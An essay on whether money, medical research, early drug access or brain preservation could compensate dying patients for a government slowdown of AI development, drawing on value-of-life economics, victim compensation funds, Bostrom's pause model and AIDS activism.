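In October 1988, AIDS activists blockaded the headquarters of the US Food and Drug Administration to demand faster access to experimental drugs. Those drugs already existed, and the activists knew which officials were holding them up. But someone dying of a brain tumor in 2026 can't name the treatment that a slowdown in AI development would delay, which makes it much harder to campaign against the delay.

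Company leaders do talk about cures. In a 2024 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, imagined AI fitting a century of scientific progress into a decade. Haggstrom suspects that glory and ambition drive Amodei more than money does. Yet Amodei also signed the July letter calling for tools to slow AI down. In *The men building AI want us to fear it*, Samrat X and Sharma (2026) count him, Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman among those who now back calls for a slowdown, perhaps for self-serving reasons.

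The clearest arguments that delay would cause deaths come from writers on the long-term future of AI, such as Bostrom and wolajacy. The opponents of restraint quoted earlier mostly gave other reasons, such as beating China or resisting government control. Those few opponents may not represent everyone who wants faster AI, and dying people have little time to lobby. But compensating patients would not address a president's fear of losing to China or an investor's fear of losing money.

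## Whether money can compensate for a lost chance of survival

A government might still pay patients for a delay because it thought this was fair, even if the payment did nothing to reduce pressure to develop AI quickly. It would need a price for a lost chance of survival, and regulators already use one.

### The value of a statistical life

Suppose 10,000 workers each accept an extra $1,000 a year for a job that adds one in 10,000 to their annual risk of dying. On average, the added risk kills one of them each year, and together they receive $10 million for bearing it. Economists call the $10 million the value of a statistical life. US regulators use somewhat higher figures to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. Most of the research infers the figure from the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs, according to *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth*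 (Pratt and Zeckhauser, 1996).

Multiplying the lost chance of survival by $10 million works well enough for a healthy 30-year-old. If a slowdown lowers her chance of living to see a cure by one in 10,000, $1,000 should compensate her. But someone who accepts $1,000 for that risk would not accept $10 million for certain death. The $10 million figure is the rate at which people accept money for risk when the risk is close to zero, and that rate changes as death becomes likely.

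### Why the price rises near death

Imagine that the same woman now has an illness that gives her a 90% chance of dying within the year, and that she has no use for money after her death. She has only about one chance in ten of living to spend a payment, so she needs about $10,000 to accept the same extra risk. If her chance of dying is 99%, she needs about $100,000. In general, the payment is

rV / (1 − p − r)

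where r is the extra risk, p is the risk she already faces, and V is the value of a statistical life for someone in no other danger.

Pratt and Zeckhauser use the term "dead-anyway effect" for the way a high risk of death raises the amount a person should pay to reduce it. In their example of Russian roulette, most people would pay more to remove the only bullet from a six-chamber gun than to remove one of four. A rational player should pay more to remove one of four, because the three remaining bullets still leave an even chance of dying, and money saved would be worth little to a player who died.

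When people pay to reduce a risk, a second effect works against this one. The more they pay, the poorer they become, and the more they need their remaining money. Pratt and Zeckhauser note that this wealth effect reverses when people receive money for accepting a risk. Each extra dollar means less to someone who has already received a lot, so both effects raise the price of accepting the risk.

The payment a person needs to accept an added risk of death rises quickly with the risk they already face. In one numerical example, a person has wealth of 50, which gives them a utility of 10 + 5 ln(50) if they live and ln(50) if they die. They would need about 20 to accept an increase in the risk of death from zero to 6.25%. For the same increase of 6.25 percentage points, they would need about 75 if the risk started at 75%, and about 198 if it started at 93.75%, where the increase would make death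 certain.

Insurance can cancel the dead-anyway effect. *The Dead-anyway Effect Revis(it)ed* (2002) points out that the usual explanation of the effect assumes people can't buy annuities or life insurance. If they could, a patient with a one-in-ten chance of surviving could give an insurer $1,000 in return for $10,000 if she lived. A government could do the same by promising $10,000 only to survivors, at an average cost of $1,000 per patient. But insurance can't stop additional money from becoming less useful as a person gets richer.

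### When unlimited money isn't enough

Let c be a person's yearly spending, with c = 1 at its present level, and suppose that a year of life is worth

6 − 1/c

to that person. At present a year is worth 5. A small increase in spending adds value at a rate of 1, so a year of life is worth five years' spending. That is a realistic figure, since $10 million spread over 40 remaining years is $250,000 a year, or five times a yearly spending of $50,000.

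Doubling the person's spending raises the value of a year to 5.5, and multiplying their spending by ten raises it to 5.9, but no amount of money raises it above 6.

Now take a man who can expect ten more years of life if AI is slowed, and L years on top of that if it isn't. Without the slowdown, his future is worth 5 × (10 + L). With the slowdown and unlimited money, it is worth at most 6 × 10 = 60, a gain of 10 over what those ten years are worth now. Money can compensate him only if

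5 × (10 + L) < 60

which means that the delay must cost him less than two expected years of life.

The limit comes from the assumption that the value of a year has a ceiling. Other functions have none. Both 5 + ln(c) and 3 + 2√c also make a year worth 5 at present and give the same value to small sums, but they keep rising as spending grows. The table shows the total that the man would need over his ten years if he now spends $50,000 a year:

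| Expected years lost | At a constant $250,000 a year | With 6 − 1/c | With 5 + ln(c) | With 3 + 2√c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $25,000 | $26,000 | $26,000 | $25,000 |
| 1 | $250,000 | $500,000 | $324,000 | $281,000 |
| 1.9 | $475,000 | $9.5 million | $793,000 | $588,000 |
| 2 | $500,000 | No sum is enough | $859,000 | $625,000 |
| 10 | $2.5 million | No sum is enough | $74 million | $5.6 million |
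| 40 | $10 million | No sum is enough | $243 trillion | $60 million |

The functions give similar figures for small losses, which economists can observe in wages. They give very different figures for large losses, and few people's behavior shows how much a dying person values a large sum of money. But even the lowest figure in the last row, apart from the constant rate, is far more than any government could pay to millions of patients.

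With the first function, money fails whenever a delay takes more than a sixth of a person's expected remaining life. If a cure would come in a year and everything depended on surviving until then, the limit would be a yearly risk of death of about 17%. An 80-year-old American with a 5% risk would need 36% more to spend every year for life, which could mean centuries if the cure stopped aging. No sum would be enough for a patient with a one-in-four chance of dying. (These figures leave out whatever safety the delay buys, which is also worth something to both of them.)

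### People who care about their heirs

People who expect to die can still value money if they care about who inherits it. Suppose a grandmother has ten years left and two grandchildren with 60 years each, and she values a gain to either of them half as much as a gain to herself. Unlimited money for all three is worth up to 10 + 0.5 × 120 = 70 to her, instead of 10. Money can then fully compensate her for a loss of up to 14 expected years, but not for a loss of 40.

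The dead-anyway effect can be reversed. Pratt and Zeckhauser mention a parent whose family would lose an income if the parent died. Such a parent may value money more in death than in life, which is one reason to buy life insurance. The parent would then need a smaller payment as the risk rose.

In principle, money can compensate a person even for certain death, if they value leaving it to heirs and that value has no upper limit. In Pratt and Zeckhauser's numerical example, where both conditions hold, the person would agree to certain death for about 140 billion times their wealth.

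### Broome's objection

The philosopher John Broome thinks pricing the risk of death was a mistake from the start. *Trying to Value a Life* (Broome 1978) begins with the idea that a loss is worth the sum that would fully compensate the loser. No finite sum is enough for someone who will die at once and can't leave money to anyone. Economists avoided this difficulty by asking how much money people would accept for a risk of death, before anyone knew who would die.

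Broome argues that valuing lives by the payments people accept for small risks takes advantage of their ignorance. In his example, a computer has listed everyone whom a project will kill and sealed the names in a box. If officials open the box, the victims will refuse any amount of money. If they leave it shut, everyone will accept a modest payment for a small risk, and the project will go ahead and kill the same people. By the same method, a project that will kill a thousand unknown people can look better than one that will kill a single known person.

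He argues that a project that kills someone can't leave everybody at least as well off, but may still be right. He doesn't conclude that life has infinite value. He compares money to roses, which also can't make up for a major loss. On this view, a slowdown that led to one patient's death could not be a Pareto improvement, however generous the payments. Neither could racing ahead if it led to a catastrophe, since nobody could compensate the dead.

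Pratt and Zeckhauser defend judging policies by what people would choose before knowing how rich or how ill they will be. If everyone were equally wealthy, people in that position would want public money to go wherever it removed the most risk per dollar. They would not spend more on the dying merely because the dying would pay more for the same reduction in risk. A dying patient's price is high because money is worth less to that patient, while the lost chance of survival may be no larger than anyone else's. The price is therefore what it would take to win the patient's consent, but it is a poor guide to how much society should spend.

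A slowdown in AI falls somewhere between the sealed box and an ordinary risk. Even years later, nobody could list the patients whom faster AI would have saved, so officials would not be hiding names. Broome doubts that this matters, because particular people will die whether or not anyone can identify them. His charge of unfairness is strongest if the government offers everyone the same small sum, since it could learn from medical records that a hospice patient is far more likely to lose than a student is.

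A worldwide scheme would raise another problem, because poor people accept less money for the same risk. Broome's *The Value of Life in the Social Cost of Carbon* criticizes the US Environmental Protection Agency, which in 2023 valued lives by what people are willing to pay, without adjusting for differences in wealth. A fund that did this would treat a lost year in Nigeria as a much smaller harm than a lost year in Norway.

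### What governments have paid for deaths

Eleven days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress created a fund for the injured and the families of the dead. Anyone who claimed from it gave up the right to sue. Feinberg, Biros and colleagues, in *Final Report*, put the fund's total payments at $7.049 billion, for 2,880 deaths and 2,680 injuries. The average payment for a death was more than $2 million.

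Hadfield (2005), in *The September 11th Victim Compensation Fund*, explains that the fund started each family's award with the victim's lost earnings. It normally added $250,000 for other losses, plus $100,000 for a spouse and for each dependent. It then subtracted life insurance and pensions, which reduced the total for deaths from $8.5 billion to $6 billion.

About 97% of the families of the dead took the money, and Feinberg told the Associated Press that only 80 lawsuits were filed, according to CBS News. Families chose the fund over suing partly because Congress had also limited the airlines' liability to their insurance, which made a lawsuit less attractive.

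The money did not settle the matter for everyone. Gillian Hadfield, the law professor who described the award rules, later surveyed and spoke to more than 150 victims and relatives. According to *Choosing Cash or the Courthouse* (Craig, 2008), more than half of those who chose the fund found the choice difficult, and some felt the money was meant to keep them quiet. A quarter were unsure they had chosen correctly, and a tenth regretted their choice. The few plaintiffs Hadfield reached wanted facts, accountability and change.

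An experiment gives better evidence of what money does by itself. In *Victim Compensation Funds and Tort Litigation Following Incidents of Mass Violence*, Heaton, Waggoner and Morikawa asked 1,558 Americans to imagine that a shooting at a concert had injured a friend or relative. They varied the size of the loss and whether a fund paid compensation. People were less likely to want to sue if a fund paid, even when they could take the money and sue as well. The effect depended on how much of the financial loss the payment covered, but a substantial share said they would still sue after receiving the full amount. The shooting was imaginary, but the answers fit what the September 11 families said.

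Paying according to earnings caused resentment. Firefighters' widows asked why they got less than stockbrokers' widows. Feinberg and colleagues suggest equal payments might be better in future.

Congress reopened the September 11th Victim Compensation Fund (VCF) in 2011 for people who had become ill after working or living near the attack sites. It set a limit of $2.775 billion, which later Congresses raised and then removed. By the end of August 2026, the reopened fund had awarded $18.56 billion (VCF, 2026). The fund relies largely on simple rules about exposure to establish what caused an illness. Search-and-rescue workers, for example, normally qualify if they spent at least four hours at the World Trade Center in the first four days (Szymendera, 2024). A slowdown in AI would leave no such record of exposure, because every patient with a serious illness would have waited through it.

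The Radiation Exposure Compensation Act of 1990 avoided most arguments about cause in the same way. It covered people who had developed certain diseases after mining uranium or living downwind of American nuclear tests. They had to show where they had lived or worked, but not that radiation had caused the illness. Congress apologized to them, and the law gave uranium miners $100,000, workers at the test sites up to $75,000 and people downwind $50,000. It lapsed in 2024, after more than $2.5 billion had been paid out, and Congress revived it a year later with higher payments and more places covered.

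Anyone who took the money gave up further claims against the government. The law probably didn't prevent many lawsuits, because federal courts had already rejected the main ones in the 1980s. The payments also came decades after the tests that made people ill, so they could not have bought consent to those tests. People in New Mexico, where the first atomic bomb exploded, spent years campaigning against their exclusion from the law.

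Hazard pay goes to the person at risk, before any death. Someone who takes a dangerous job for higher wages has accepted the bargain, at least if other work was available. Soldiers have less choice. American troops in a combat zone receive an extra $225 a month, or $2,700 a year. In the first few years of the Iraq war, about four in every 1,000 died each year. At $10 million per statistical life, full compensation for that risk would be $40,000 a year, about 15 times as much. Soldiers also receive tax relief, and their families receive death benefits, so the gap is smaller than it looks. Many serve for reasons other than money. But hazard pay alone clearly does not fully compensate for the danger, and the fact that soldiers under orders accept it is weak evidence of what patients would accept.

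Claimants to the September 11 fund had lawsuits to give up, but a dying patient's family would probably have no case against a government that had slowed AI. A fund for patients would therefore have a weaker effect. Payment might still make the family less angry, but none of these programs provides good evidence that compensation for deaths reduces opposition to the policy that caused them.

### Is anyone owed a technology that doesn't exist?

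Governments often make choices that delay cures. When a legislature cuts funding for cancer research, some future patients will presumably die as a result, but few people think their families are owed compensation. Patients have no property right in a drug that hasn't been invented. Germany's constitutional court reasoned similarly when it ruled that nuclear companies could not claim compensation for extra years of operation that parliament had granted and then canceled.

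The obvious reply is that a restraint on AI not only withholds help but also stops other people from providing it. A bystander who declines to throw a drowning man a rope behaves badly, but one who stops someone else from throwing it does something worse. Similarly, if the government stopped a company that was about to produce a cure, the patients would have a stronger complaint than they would after a budget cut.

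But suppose the only rescue boat must steer through a crowd of swimmers to reach the man. He has no right to be rescued that way, and someone who stops the boat does not wrong him. Supporters of a restraint see advanced AI as that kind of rescue. Opponents think that AI endangers few people, or that careful developers could avoid the harm. The strength of a patient's claim therefore depends partly on how dangerous AI really is, which is what the two sides disagree about.

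Whether money can compensate for a lost chance of survival also depends on how close the cure is. A patient whose promising AI-designed drug is stuck in a halted trial can identify something the slowdown took away, while someone who hopes that a superintelligence will one day end aging has only a forecast of what they might have gained.

Even patients with no right to the technology might have a claim to some help. If everyone else becomes safer because a few people wait and die, it seems fair for the others to share the burden. That argument supports a reasonable payment, but it does not require the government to pay as much as the patient would demand for giving up a chance of survival.

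### Paying before death or paying the heirs

Suppose the United States slows AI for a year in which three million Americans die, and experts estimate that faster AI would have saved a tenth of them. At $2 million per life lost to the delay, compensation would total $600 billion. Nobody can tell which tenth would have lived, so the government could pay every bereaved family $200,000.

It could instead pay people in advance, according to their risk. A healthy 22-year-old with a 0.07% chance of dying that year would receive $140, an 80-year-old with a 5% chance would receive $10,000, and a patient with a 25% chance would receive $50,000. The total would be about the same.

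Advance payment reaches the person who bears the loss. The patient can spend the money on a better last year, or on a trip to see a daughter overseas. Payment to heirs gives the patient only the knowledge that it will come, and patients with no one to leave it to don't get even that. But it does help a family that has just lost a parent's wages, and it gives a large sum to the families of those who die instead of small sums to many patients, most of whom will survive.

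Broome's objection applies to both methods. People who die after being paid in advance accepted a sum they would have refused had they known they would die, and paying heirs does not compensate the person who died. Paying according to risk at least uses what the government knows, but it still pays the sickest too little, because the minimum they would accept rises faster than their risk.

The government could let patients choose. The 80-year-old could take $10,000 now or a guarantee that the heirs would receive $200,000 if the patient died within the year. The two options would cost the government the same on average. Private insurers would rarely offer such terms to someone already dying, so the government would have to provide them. It would also have to use medical records to estimate each patient's odds of dying, and it could not let patients choose after a new diagnosis. Otherwise, those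 who had just received bad news would all pick the larger sum.

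## Paying in kind: medicine, early access and brain preservation

Cash compensates badly for a lost chance of survival, partly because each extra dollar means less to someone who may soon die. Another chance of survival doesn't have that weakness, so a government that slowed AI could compensate the old and the sick in kind, with better medicine, earlier access to experimental drugs, or preservation of their brains after death in the hope of later revival. If people press for faster AI development because they fear dying before it can help them, these offers should make them more willing to wait.

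### If death rates fell during a pause

Bostrom tested something close to this by changing the death rate in his model of when to launch superintelligence. He supposed that, once the system was ready, a medical breakthrough cut everyone's yearly risk of dying from 2.5% to 0.07%, the level he otherwise expects only after a successful launch. He then recalculated the best pause, first with people discounting future years at 3% a year and then at 1.5%:

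| Superintelligence is | Starting risk | Ordinary death rate, 3% | Low death rate, 3% | Low death rate, 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready now | 20% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 5.1 years |
| Ready now | 50% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 14.9 years |
| Ready now | 80% | 6.3 years | 18.0 years | 33.8 years |
| Five years away | 20% | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| Five years away | 50% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |
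| Five years away | 80% | 2.2 years | 7.4 years | 22.2 years |

Bostrom calls the effect at a 3% discount rate fairly limited, although some of the pauses grow almost fivefold. He gives two reasons. First, safety progress is fastest in the first 1.3 years, so further waiting adds less safety. Second, the risk of dying is only part of the loss from waiting. People in the model lose about 2.5% a year to that risk and another 3% to impatience, or 5.5% in total. The breakthrough removes nearly all of the first loss and none of the second, which leaves 3.1%. At a discount rate of 1.5%, it cuts the total from 4% to 1.6%, a larger proportional drop.

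The last column changes the death rate and the discount rate together, so it can't show how much each one matters. A simpler version of the model, without risk aversion, can. Suppose that life after a launch is twice as good and that safety work cuts the risk by 5% a year. The highest risk at which people should launch is then

[b / (b + r)] × [1 − a / (2b)]

where b is the yearly death rate before the launch plus the discount rate, a is the same sum after the launch, and r is 0.051, the continuous equivalent of 5% a year.

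| Death rate before launch | Highest acceptable risk, 3% | Highest acceptable risk, 1.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (ordinary) | 37% | 35% |
| 1.25% | 29% | 25% |
| 0.07% | 19% | 12% |

At ordinary death rates, the discount rate hardly matters here. It matters much more once people have stopped dying of old age, because impatience is then almost the only reason to hurry. In the middle row, even a large medical advance makes people only slightly more willing to wait. Halving the death rate would be one of the greatest achievements in the history of medicine, but it would lower the acceptable risk by only 8 to 10 percentage points.

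In the bottom row, launching superintelligence no longer lengthens anyone's life. People still launch it because they want the better life that comes afterward, and Bostrom notes that they might not wait very long even if nobody died.

People might become more patient before a treatment arrived if they were confident it was coming. Bostrom imagines that everyone becomes confident that medicine will slow age-related decline by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years would then carry about the same risk of death as waiting 9.5 years does now (5 + 0.1 × 45), so most people would have time to wait for very safe AI. But he doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is without superintelligence, and the breakthrough wouldn't help a patient with a year to live.

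### What medicine can gain from today's AI

In August 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote on X that it would be possible to cure most human disease in about five to ten years. But as of October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not fully approved any drug discovered or designed by AI. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a treatment for psoriasis, a skin disease that seldom kills. The FDA should decide on it in early 2027. People disagree about whether zasocitinib counts as an AI drug, because its discoverers relied on physics-based simulation as well as machine learning. At least two earlier candidates failed, one in the first phase of trials and one in the second.

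Companies designed the drugs now reaching the FDA with tools several years old, so this record is weak evidence of what the models of late 2026 can find. The delay between design and approval matters more. The first phase of trials takes several months, the second up to two years and the third one to four years. About 70% of drugs pass the first phase, 33% the second and 25% to 30% the third, so six or seven in 100 get through all three. If AI chose better drugs and doubled the pass rate in the second phase, 12 to 14 would get through, but patients would wait just as long for each one.

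For someone with less than five years to live, almost any new drug that could arrive in time is already in trials or close to them, so a pause in training more capable models would barely delay it. Faster trials would help that person more. In March 2020, British researchers began a large, simple trial of Covid treatments in ordinary hospitals, and by June they had found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. Few trials could match that speed, because hospitals had thousands of Covid patients at once and the disease killed within weeks. Researchers testing a drug against aging might have to follow people for years.

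Supporters of faster AI development can reply that superintelligence might predict a drug's effects well enough to make most trials unnecessary. That is possible, but regulators would first have to trust the predictions, and checking them against results in real patients would also take time.

Money could help with the trials. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) spends roughly $48 billion a year on medical research, and about a tenth of that goes to its institute on aging. Payments to bereaved American families might cost $600 billion. A tenth of that would more than double the NIH's budget, although laboratories couldn't hire trained scientists fast enough to spend it well at first. Unlike paying families, funding research wouldn't require anyone to work out which patients faster AI would have saved.

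### Exempting medical AI

An exemption for medicine would cost even less, and many specialized models wouldn't need one. Evo 2, a biology model released in 2025, was trained on DNA from a vast range of species using about 2 × 10^24 operations. That is well below the Sanders–Casar pause's threshold of 10^25 but above the 10^24 limit in MIRI's draft treaty, so a model like it would need special permission under the treaty.

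General models are hard to exempt because the abilities that make them useful to drug companies, such as reading thousands of papers, planning experiments and writing code, also make them useful for building better models. If officials exempted every model that its maker described as medical, each leading company would soon set up a medical division to qualify. Officials could instead exempt only models trained solely on biological data, and let hospitals and drug companies buy as much time as they liked on existing general models. AI Futures' 70% rule would already allow those purchases.

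Biology models have their own dangers, because knowledge that helps to design a vaccine can also help to design a pathogen. Bostrom mentions new bioweapons as one way that specialized AI could raise death rates during a pause. An exemption without safety checks might therefore lead to deaths among the people it was supposed to compensate.

### The access rules that AIDS activists won

Early access to experimental drugs has a much longer record, most of it due to AIDS. When activists founded the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power (ACT UP) in New York in March 1987, the FDA was just approving AZT, the first drug against HIV. New drugs often took most of a decade to reach patients, and people with AIDS usually died within a couple of years of diagnosis. ACT UP's members staged the 1988 blockade of the FDA, and they also taught themselves virology and trial design and wrote detailed proposals for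 reform.

Over five years, the government changed its rules four times:

| Year | Change | What it allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | Treatment use of unapproved drugs | Seriously ill patients could take a promising drug before its approval |
| 1988 | Faster approval for life-threatening diseases | The FDA could approve a drug after the second phase of trials |
| 1992 | Parallel track | People with AIDS who couldn't join a trial could get the drug while the trial was running |
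| 1992 | Accelerated approval | A company could win approval by improving a measure such as immune-cell counts, and prove the benefit to patients later |

Activists deserve only part of the credit, because the first rule came before the blockade, and the Reagan administration and drug companies also wanted lighter regulation. But the parallel track was largely the activists' idea. Anthony Fauci, who ran the government's AIDS research, endorsed it in 1989, and more than 20,000 people received the second AIDS drug, ddI, before the FDA approved it in October 1991.

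### Did the protests stop?

The protesters moved to other targets. In May 1990, about a thousand people demonstrated at the NIH to demand more research and more women and people of color in trials. The following January, activists broke into a live CBS news broadcast and occupied Grand Central Terminal. In October 1992, they threw the ashes of friends and lovers over the White House fence.

Some AIDS activists changed their minds about faster drug approval. Several of ACT UP's drug experts left in 1992 to form the Treatment Action Group. In 1994 the group asked the FDA not to rush the approval of saquinavir, the first of a new class of AIDS drugs, before a larger trial had shown how well it worked. Other activists were furious, but its members had seen thousands of people take drugs without anyone learning whether the drugs kept them alive.

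ACT UP shrank during the 1990s. Many members had died, others were exhausted, and from 1996, combinations of drugs allowed people to live with AIDS for decades. US deaths from HIV fell by 47% in 1997. No one can cleanly separate these causes, but the timing suggests that access to weak drugs redirected the protest and that effective drugs did more to end it.

The comparison with AIDS activism makes payment in kind look better suited to AI than it is. AIDS activists received roughly what they had asked for, whereas a patient who hopes superintelligence will cure her would receive only a substitute if she were given a place in a drug trial.

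### What early access did for patients

The AIDS drugs of the early 1990s helped only modestly, because the virus soon became resistant to any single drug. In 1993, a large European trial found that people who started AZT before they had symptoms lived no longer than those who waited. Fast approval mattered far more once good drugs existed. The FDA approved indinavir in 42 days in early 1996, when thousands of Americans with AIDS were dying every month.

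Wider access has also harmed patients. In the 1990s, tens of thousands of American women with breast cancer had very high doses of chemotherapy followed by a transplant of their own bone marrow. Many had sued their insurers to get it. Relatively few joined trials, because they could get the treatment without risking assignment to the comparison group, and this delayed the results. When the results were published around 2000, most trials had found no gain in survival, and the treatment had killed some patients.

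Accelerated approval has a mixed record in cancer. Ian Liu and two colleagues at Harvard examined 46 uses of cancer drugs that the FDA had approved this way between 2013 and 2017. More than five years after approval, companies had shown a clinical benefit for only 43% of those uses.

As a rough estimate, suppose a patient has a 25% chance of dying within the year and, as before, that faster AI would have saved a tenth of the patients who die. The delay then lowers this patient's chance of survival by 2.5 percentage points. Suppose also that the patient could get an experimental drug that would halve the risk of death if it worked. A drug entering the second phase of trials has about a 9% chance of passing both remaining phases, so access would raise the chance of survival by about 1.1 points. For a drug entering the third phase, the gain is about 3.4 points. Access to late-stage drugs could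 therefore make up for the loss, at least before counting side effects, but many patients have no such drug to ask for. Access to earlier drugs would make up for less than half of the loss.

The main obstacle is now drug companies rather than the FDA, which allows more than 99% of requests to use an unapproved drug outside a trial. Companies often refuse, either because they have little of the drug to spare or because a death outside the trial could complicate approval. The Right to Try Act of 2018 lets patients bypass the FDA, but it doesn't oblige companies to supply anything, and few patients have used it. A government that wanted to compensate patients with early access would have to pay companies to make more of the drug, and to record what happened to everyone who took it.

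### Preserving the brain

In 2026, Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston, a neuroscientist at Monash University, proposed offering to preserve the brains of people who would otherwise die in the next few years. He accepts that people who are certain to die may rationally take an enormous gamble on superintelligence. Preservation would make their deaths less certain, so they would have less reason to gamble on fast and dangerous AI development.

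Brain preservation starts soon after the heart stops. A team pumps chemicals through the blood vessels to protect the brain's structure, then stores the body or the brain at very low temperatures. In one method, aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation, the chemicals bind proteins in place before cooling. Preservation assumes that long-term memory lies mainly in the brain's structure, particularly the connections between neurons. Some evidence for this comes from surgeries in which doctors cool patients until their hearts and measurable brain activity stop for half an hour. The patients routinely wake with their memories intact. Nobody has revived a preserved person, but a future doctor might repair the brain, or a future engineer might scan it and run a working copy, called a whole brain emulation, on a computer.

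Zeleznikow-Johnston points out that it is inconsistent to expect superintelligence to master biology but think a well-preserved brain is beyond saving. He suspects that copying a preserved brain would be easier than reversing aging in a living body.

The earlier test of who gains from a year's delay can include a chance of revival, s. If revival requires a successful launch and is as good as survival, waiting improves a patient's prospects when

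d > (1 − x)m(1 − s) / [1 − m(1 − s)]

where, as before, x is the risk from launching now, d is the amount by which a year's wait cuts it, and m is the patient's risk of dying that year. With x at 20%, the smallest worthwhile cut in AI risk is:

| Chance of revival | 80-year-old (5% risk of dying) | Patient with a 25% risk of dying |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 points | 27 points |
| 5% | 4.0 points | 25 points |
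| 25% | 3.1 points | 18 points |
| 75% | 1.0 point | 5.3 points |

A 25% chance of revival would let the sicker patient gain from a year's delay if that year made AI far safer, but a 5% chance would change almost nothing.

### What the experts estimated

Supporters of preservation most often quote two figures, 40% and 25%, from surveys of neuroscientists and doctors. Neither is an estimate of the chance that a preserved patient will wake up.

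Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists, of whom 230 finished. Respondents gave a median probability of 41% that a brain "successfully preserved" by the aldehyde method would retain enough information to decode, in theory, "at least some long-term memories". They gave a median of 40% that an emulation reproducing an animal's memory-guided behavior could in theory be built, and 62% if researchers had recorded the brain's activity while the animal was alive.

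The median answer was 41%, but answers clustered around 10% and 75%, so the typical neuroscientist was either very doubtful or fairly confident. Specialists in how the brain stores memories gave a median of 30%, compared with 50% among other respondents, though chance could explain the gap. Only 12% of the specialists and 7% of the others replied to the invitation, but the email mentioned only a survey on the neuroscience of memory, which should have kept preservation enthusiasts from being overrepresented.

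*Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2026) surveyed 334 American physicians through a paid online panel in October 2025. The survey described an elderly patient preserved within minutes of cardiac arrest, with scans and biopsies showing the brain intact down to its synapses. The physicians gave a median estimate of 25.5% for the chance that enough of the information underlying memory and personality survived for some future technology, however distant, to make revival possible. When asked how plausible some form of revival was, in a question that did not describe an ideal case, 28% called it plausible and 47% implausible.

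Both figures assume that preservation has gone well and concern what might be possible in principle. Estimating a real patient's chances requires multiplying by several other uncertain probabilities. If preservation goes that well half the time, there is a 50% chance that somebody develops revival, and the storage lasts in 80% of cases, then 25% becomes 5%.

Storage may have to last a long time. In 2024, the median neuroscientist surveyed expected the first human emulation around 2125, though AI has advanced quickly since then. According to *Swiss public attitudes to human cryopreservation*, the oldest cryopreservation provider has operated for 53 years. A copy also might not be the same person. Zeleznikow-Johnston notes in *According to doctors, how feasible is preserving the dying for future revival?* (2026) that the researchers didn't ask the neuroscientists about this, or about whether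 an emulation would be conscious.

He also says he wants preservation to work and invites skeptics to repeat the surveys. One of his co-authors, Emil Kendziorra, works for a foundation that promotes preservation. The main worry is that describing preservation as flawless encouraged high answers. It is less of a worry that the researchers hid something, because they published their questions and data.

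Doctors were more willing to help with preservation than their doubts about revival might suggest. In the survey by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 71% would allow a dying patient to take an anticoagulant to prevent clots that interfere with preservation. About 44% would let the procedure begin before the heart stopped if the patient had chosen assisted dying and was already unconscious, while 29% were opposed. The researchers know of no country that permits starting this early. Most doctors saw preservation as no more ethically troubling than giving patients unapproved drugs.

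### Would people accept the offer?

Very few people have chosen preservation so far. Providers have preserved several hundred people worldwide, and thousands more have signed up. Surveys show much wider interest. *Comprehensive survey of United States internet users' sentiments towards cryopreservation* (Gillett, Brame and Kendiorra, 2021) found that 20% of 1,487 respondents were interested in signing up and 6% said they had decided to. If 6% of Americans really had decided to sign up, providers would have about 20 million customers instead of thousands.

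Price explains some of the gap. Preservation costs from about $28,000 to more than $200,000, and a government could pay for it. If 6% of the three million Americans who die each year accepted, at $80,000 each, this would cost about $14 billion, far below the $600 billion for payments to families. But Gillett and colleagues found that people tended to underestimate the cost, which means many of those who didn't sign up had other reasons. Someone revived in a century might wake without family, friends or a familiar world. Some people object on religious grounds. Others don't believe preservation will work, so even a generous offer can't make them more patient.

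Preservation also does nothing about aging. People would still lose their strength, memory and independence before the procedure, and would still watch their parents go through the same thing. Those who want faster AI to cure aging hope to prevent that suffering, so preservation is a poor substitute for them. Many also hope to help relatives who would never agree to be preserved. Medical research is much better compensation in these respects, because a drug that keeps people healthy for longer is worth having even if it never makes them immortal.

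Zeleznikow-Johnston doubts that fear of death is the main reason AI companies hurry. The people who set their pace are mostly middle-aged, with decades of ordinary life ahead of them, and he finds money and power a more plausible motive. He thinks the deaths still matter as an argument, because "people are dying" sounds much better than admitting that a company wants to control the most powerful technology ever built. The investor Marc Andreessen made this argument in his 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which called it "a form of murder" to let people die by preventing the AI that could have saved them.

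A credible medical program would give supporters of a slowdown an answer to that charge. It would probably not persuade Andreessen, whose examples of preventable deaths include car crashes and friendly fire in war. It might persuade a voter with a sick parent, but nobody has tested this yet. Pollsters could ask one group how long a pause they would support, and another group the same question after describing an exemption for medical AI, a larger research budget and a guaranteed place in a trial.
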